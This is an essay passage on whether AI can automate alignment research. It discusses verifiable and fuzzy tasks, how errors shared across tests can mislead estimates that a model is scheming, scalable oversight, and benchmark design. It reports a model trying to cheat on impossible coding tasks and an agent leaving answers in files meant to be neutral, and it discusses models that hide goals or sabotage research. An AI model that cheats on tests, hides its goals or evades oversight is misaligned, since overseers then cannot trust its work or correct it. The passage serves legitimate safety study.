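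Another approach uses no judges during training. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, took keywords and simple features of style, such as length, from good example answers and had a program check the model's answers for them. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 31.1 on five tests of following instructions and conversation, compared with 28.8 for training with a reward model and 28.3 with a rubric judge. This makes open-ended work partly verifiable, but only by comparison with existing answers. An original answer that used different words would score badly. The method could help a model match its examples, but the Riemann proof had no example to copy.

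### Why alignment research is a hard case

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Companies hope that AI will do more of this research as it becomes more capable, so its competence at the open-ended parts matters a great deal.

Imperfect grading may also contribute to misalignment. Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that current models misbehave mainly because of how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training. If so, training a model on badly graded alignment research could make the model less trustworthy.

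Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute set out the problem in most detail in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps people study the next. The research produces an estimate of the chance that the next model is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. They argue that even if the AI doing the research isn't scheming or trying to sabotage the work, the plan could lead people to deploy a dangerous model in the belief that it was safe.

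They call verifiable tasks such as proofs crisp, and tasks without clear criteria fuzzy. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but people recognise one when they see it. Other fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically wrong.

Experts can agree and still be mistaken. Most physicists in the 19th century, for example, believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. A benchmark that compares models with experts, as most of the Conceptual Reasoning Index does, would reward a model for sharing such a mistake.

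Alignment research has many tasks that only people can judge because researchers can't directly observe what they want to know. They can't safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does. So they study substitutes, such as its answers to questions designed to test honesty, and have to judge how much these reveal about its behaviour elsewhere.

Training reinforces the reasoning behind flawed conclusions that people approve and discourages the flaws they notice, so over time the errors that remain are the ones people don't notice. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI may make mistakes that no human would, so reviewers won't know to look for them. For instance, a model might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. AI can also produce far more research than people can carefully read, and may eventually use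 arguments that people can't follow.

This argument is mostly about the future, and the evidence for it is indirect. The paper reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, but researchers caught the cheating, and the paper acknowledges that many current errors are easy to catch. Nobody has yet measured whether reviewers miss more errors in AI research than in human research of similar difficulty.

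### Ten papers with the same mistake

Even if every paper is sound, people can make mistakes in combining them. Suppose someone initially gives a new model a 50% chance of scheming. Ten papers each report a test that a safe model would pass 90% of the time and a scheming model 30% of the time, and the new model passes all ten. If the tests are independent, each pass triples the odds that the model is safe, so the odds become 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1.

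Now suppose that all ten tests rely on one theory of how models behave, and that there is a 10% chance the theory is wrong. If it is wrong, a scheming model would pass as often as a safe one. The odds that the model is safe are then only about 10 to 1, which leaves a 9% chance that it is scheming. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would hardly change this.

Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one model also share training data and parameters. In most sciences, later experiments or practical failures eventually expose a shared mistake. Bowkis and colleagues point out that with a sufficiently powerful AI, the failure that exposes the mistake could be a catastrophe.

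They see two ways to train AI for this work, both with serious unsolved problems. The first is to train it on tasks that are easier to supervise and hope that the skill carries over. They doubt that practice on mostly verifiable tasks will be enough. Models write well, but that may not be because skill carried over from other tasks, since people can judge writing fairly reliably and have trained models on it directly. A task closer to the work itself would be predicting the results of existing honesty tests, but a model that did this perfectly would have learned only what those tests measure.

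The second way, scalable oversight, is to help people judge work that would otherwise be too hard for them. In debate, for instance, two AIs argue about a claim until a person has to decide only one small disputed point. This may make judgement easier, but someone still has to decide questions such as how relevant an experiment is. Existing methods also lack a way to combine many uncertain answers that may share a mistake.

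### Leike's case for starting anyway

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, is more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he agrees that alignment research is a hard fuzzy task and admits that his team made little progress on such tasks despite working on them for much of 2025. But he doesn't think researchers have to solve this problem before automating a large part of their work.

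His first reason is that researchers only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. They should be able to read and understand its work because alignment research is their own field.

He also thinks that researchers can already measure progress in several areas. One is weak-to-strong generalisation, which studies whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. Researchers score it by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

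PGR = (strong model with weak supervision − weak supervisor) / (strong model with correct answers − weak supervisor).

If the weak supervisor scores 60% on a task, and the strong model scores 80% after training on correct answers but 75% after training on the supervisor's answers, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 15/20 = 75%. An AI researcher can try hundreds of methods and keep those that raise this number. For areas without such a measure, Leike suggests writing a rubric, training against it and refining it until it is hard for models to exploit.

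He expects a lack of research taste to matter less than it might seem, because decisions that require it take up only a small part of his team's time. Models could try many ideas, including unpromising ones, and repeat the most interesting experiments to confirm the results. OpenAI did something similar when it gave its model 4,000 mathematical problems and kept the successes. But good proofs are much easier to separate from bad ones than good alignment results are, and repeating an experiment reduces the effect of chance without correcting mistaken assumptions in its design.

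A small part of a day's work can also determine whether the rest was worthwhile. Leike (2026) wrote in April that most alignment research "is not very crisp" and takes taste to evaluate. He gave this as the reason for starting automated researchers on scalable oversight, since progress there would let them take on fuzzier problems.

Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, replied to *Alignment is not solved* that average skill is the wrong thing to worry about. In Pfau's view, science is trustworthy because independent groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. If one model or a few similar ones do most of the research, science loses this check. People can't simply take over the parts that require judgement, because even a routine coding task involves dozens of small judgements, such as which results to plot.

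Leike agreed that shared errors are a concern, but he expects people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, which would let them notice and correct such errors. He thinks most of the small judgements don't matter much. The disagreement is therefore partly about how long people will be able to check the important results. Leike's plan looks reasonable as long as they can, but checking gets harder as AI produces more research.

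### Which parts a program or an experiment can check

Mathematical ability should help directly with the parts of alignment research that consist of proofs, and the general skill of finding things that pass a test should help with several others:

| Work | How researchers can check it | What they still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems about learning or oversight | Proof checker | Whether the assumptions hold for real models |
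| Writing code for experiments | Tests | Whether the experiment measures what matters |
| Supervising strong models with weak ones | PGR | Whether the method works where nobody knows the answers |
| Finding ways around safeguards | Whether an attack succeeds | Whether a worse attack exists |
| Auditing a model's behaviour | An AI judge, imperfectly | Whether the model behaves the same way outside the test |
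| Assessing the overall risk | No reliable check | How much each piece of evidence counts, and what the pieces share |

The advances of 2026 should help most with the first row. A model might prove, for example, that the honest side can always win a certain kind of debate if the human judge decides each small point correctly. A checker could confirm the proof within minutes. But the theorem doesn't apply to real debates if experts often get the small points wrong, and a proof checker can't test whether they do. Better theorems could still be valuable, especially if they explained when training on one task carries over to another, because that would help developers choose substitutes for tasks nobody can grade.

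Most of the other rows depend on experiments. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, thinks people should be fairly good at evaluating experimental work because it resembles normal science. He expects more trouble with conceptual research, which people have little way to evaluate except by thinking about it. But AI that is good at experiments could test and improve the methods people use to oversee conceptual work.

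Designing a good test is hard to automate. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, asked an AI agent based on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to build benchmarks for other research agents. The one it built without human direction was so easy that Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0. When a person specified in detail what to measure and supplied source material, Opus 5 scored 65.9 on one of the resulting benchmarks and 84.4 on another. In one case, an AI reviewer found that the agent had left the answers in files meant to contain neutral evidence. The comparison includes only one run without human help, and a stronger agent might do better. Still, an alignment researcher who relied on tests with flaws like these could easily conclude that a model was safer than it was.

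### Whether automated research leads to general ability

If AI that is good at checkable work helps to build better AI, as Yudkowsky expects, its successors might become good at everything else too. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that automating AI research would not be enough for this. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

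Reed starts by claiming that AI gets good at what it can practise. Code on the internet is a record of programming, but most other jobs have left only descriptions and advice. A model can read a great deal about running a company without seeing the decisions managers made or the results. Learning more efficiently from data wouldn't help if the relevant data doesn't exist. Simulating it wouldn't work either, because nobody knows what customers will want until those customers can choose. AI researchers shut away in a data centre would therefore keep raising their scores on tests of business ability without being able to tell whether they were getting better at business.

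Mathematics is an exception because a data centre can contain everything needed to pose a problem and check its proof. Reed's argument is therefore consistent with a year in which AI proved the Riemann hypothesis while its new businesses lost money. It is also consistent with the view that each ability needs its own training.

The argument is less convincing as a prediction about real companies, because they are not isolated. They pay experts for training tasks, and their customers use AI for real work every day. Reed accepts that AI could become superintelligent this way, but he expects it to take longer than people who predict a sudden leap do. He also relies on the claim that AI companies have not shown that reinforcement learning generalises widely. The experiments on small models give that claim some support, but they can't rule out that much larger models trained on much more varied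 tasks would need little practice in a new job. People can do this to some extent, as when someone opens a café without having run one before.

If Reed is right, alignment research is in a worse position than business. A company can let an AI agent run a shop, lose some money and use the results to train the next one, but researchers can't safely give a very powerful model the chance to turn against people in order to collect training data on whether it would.
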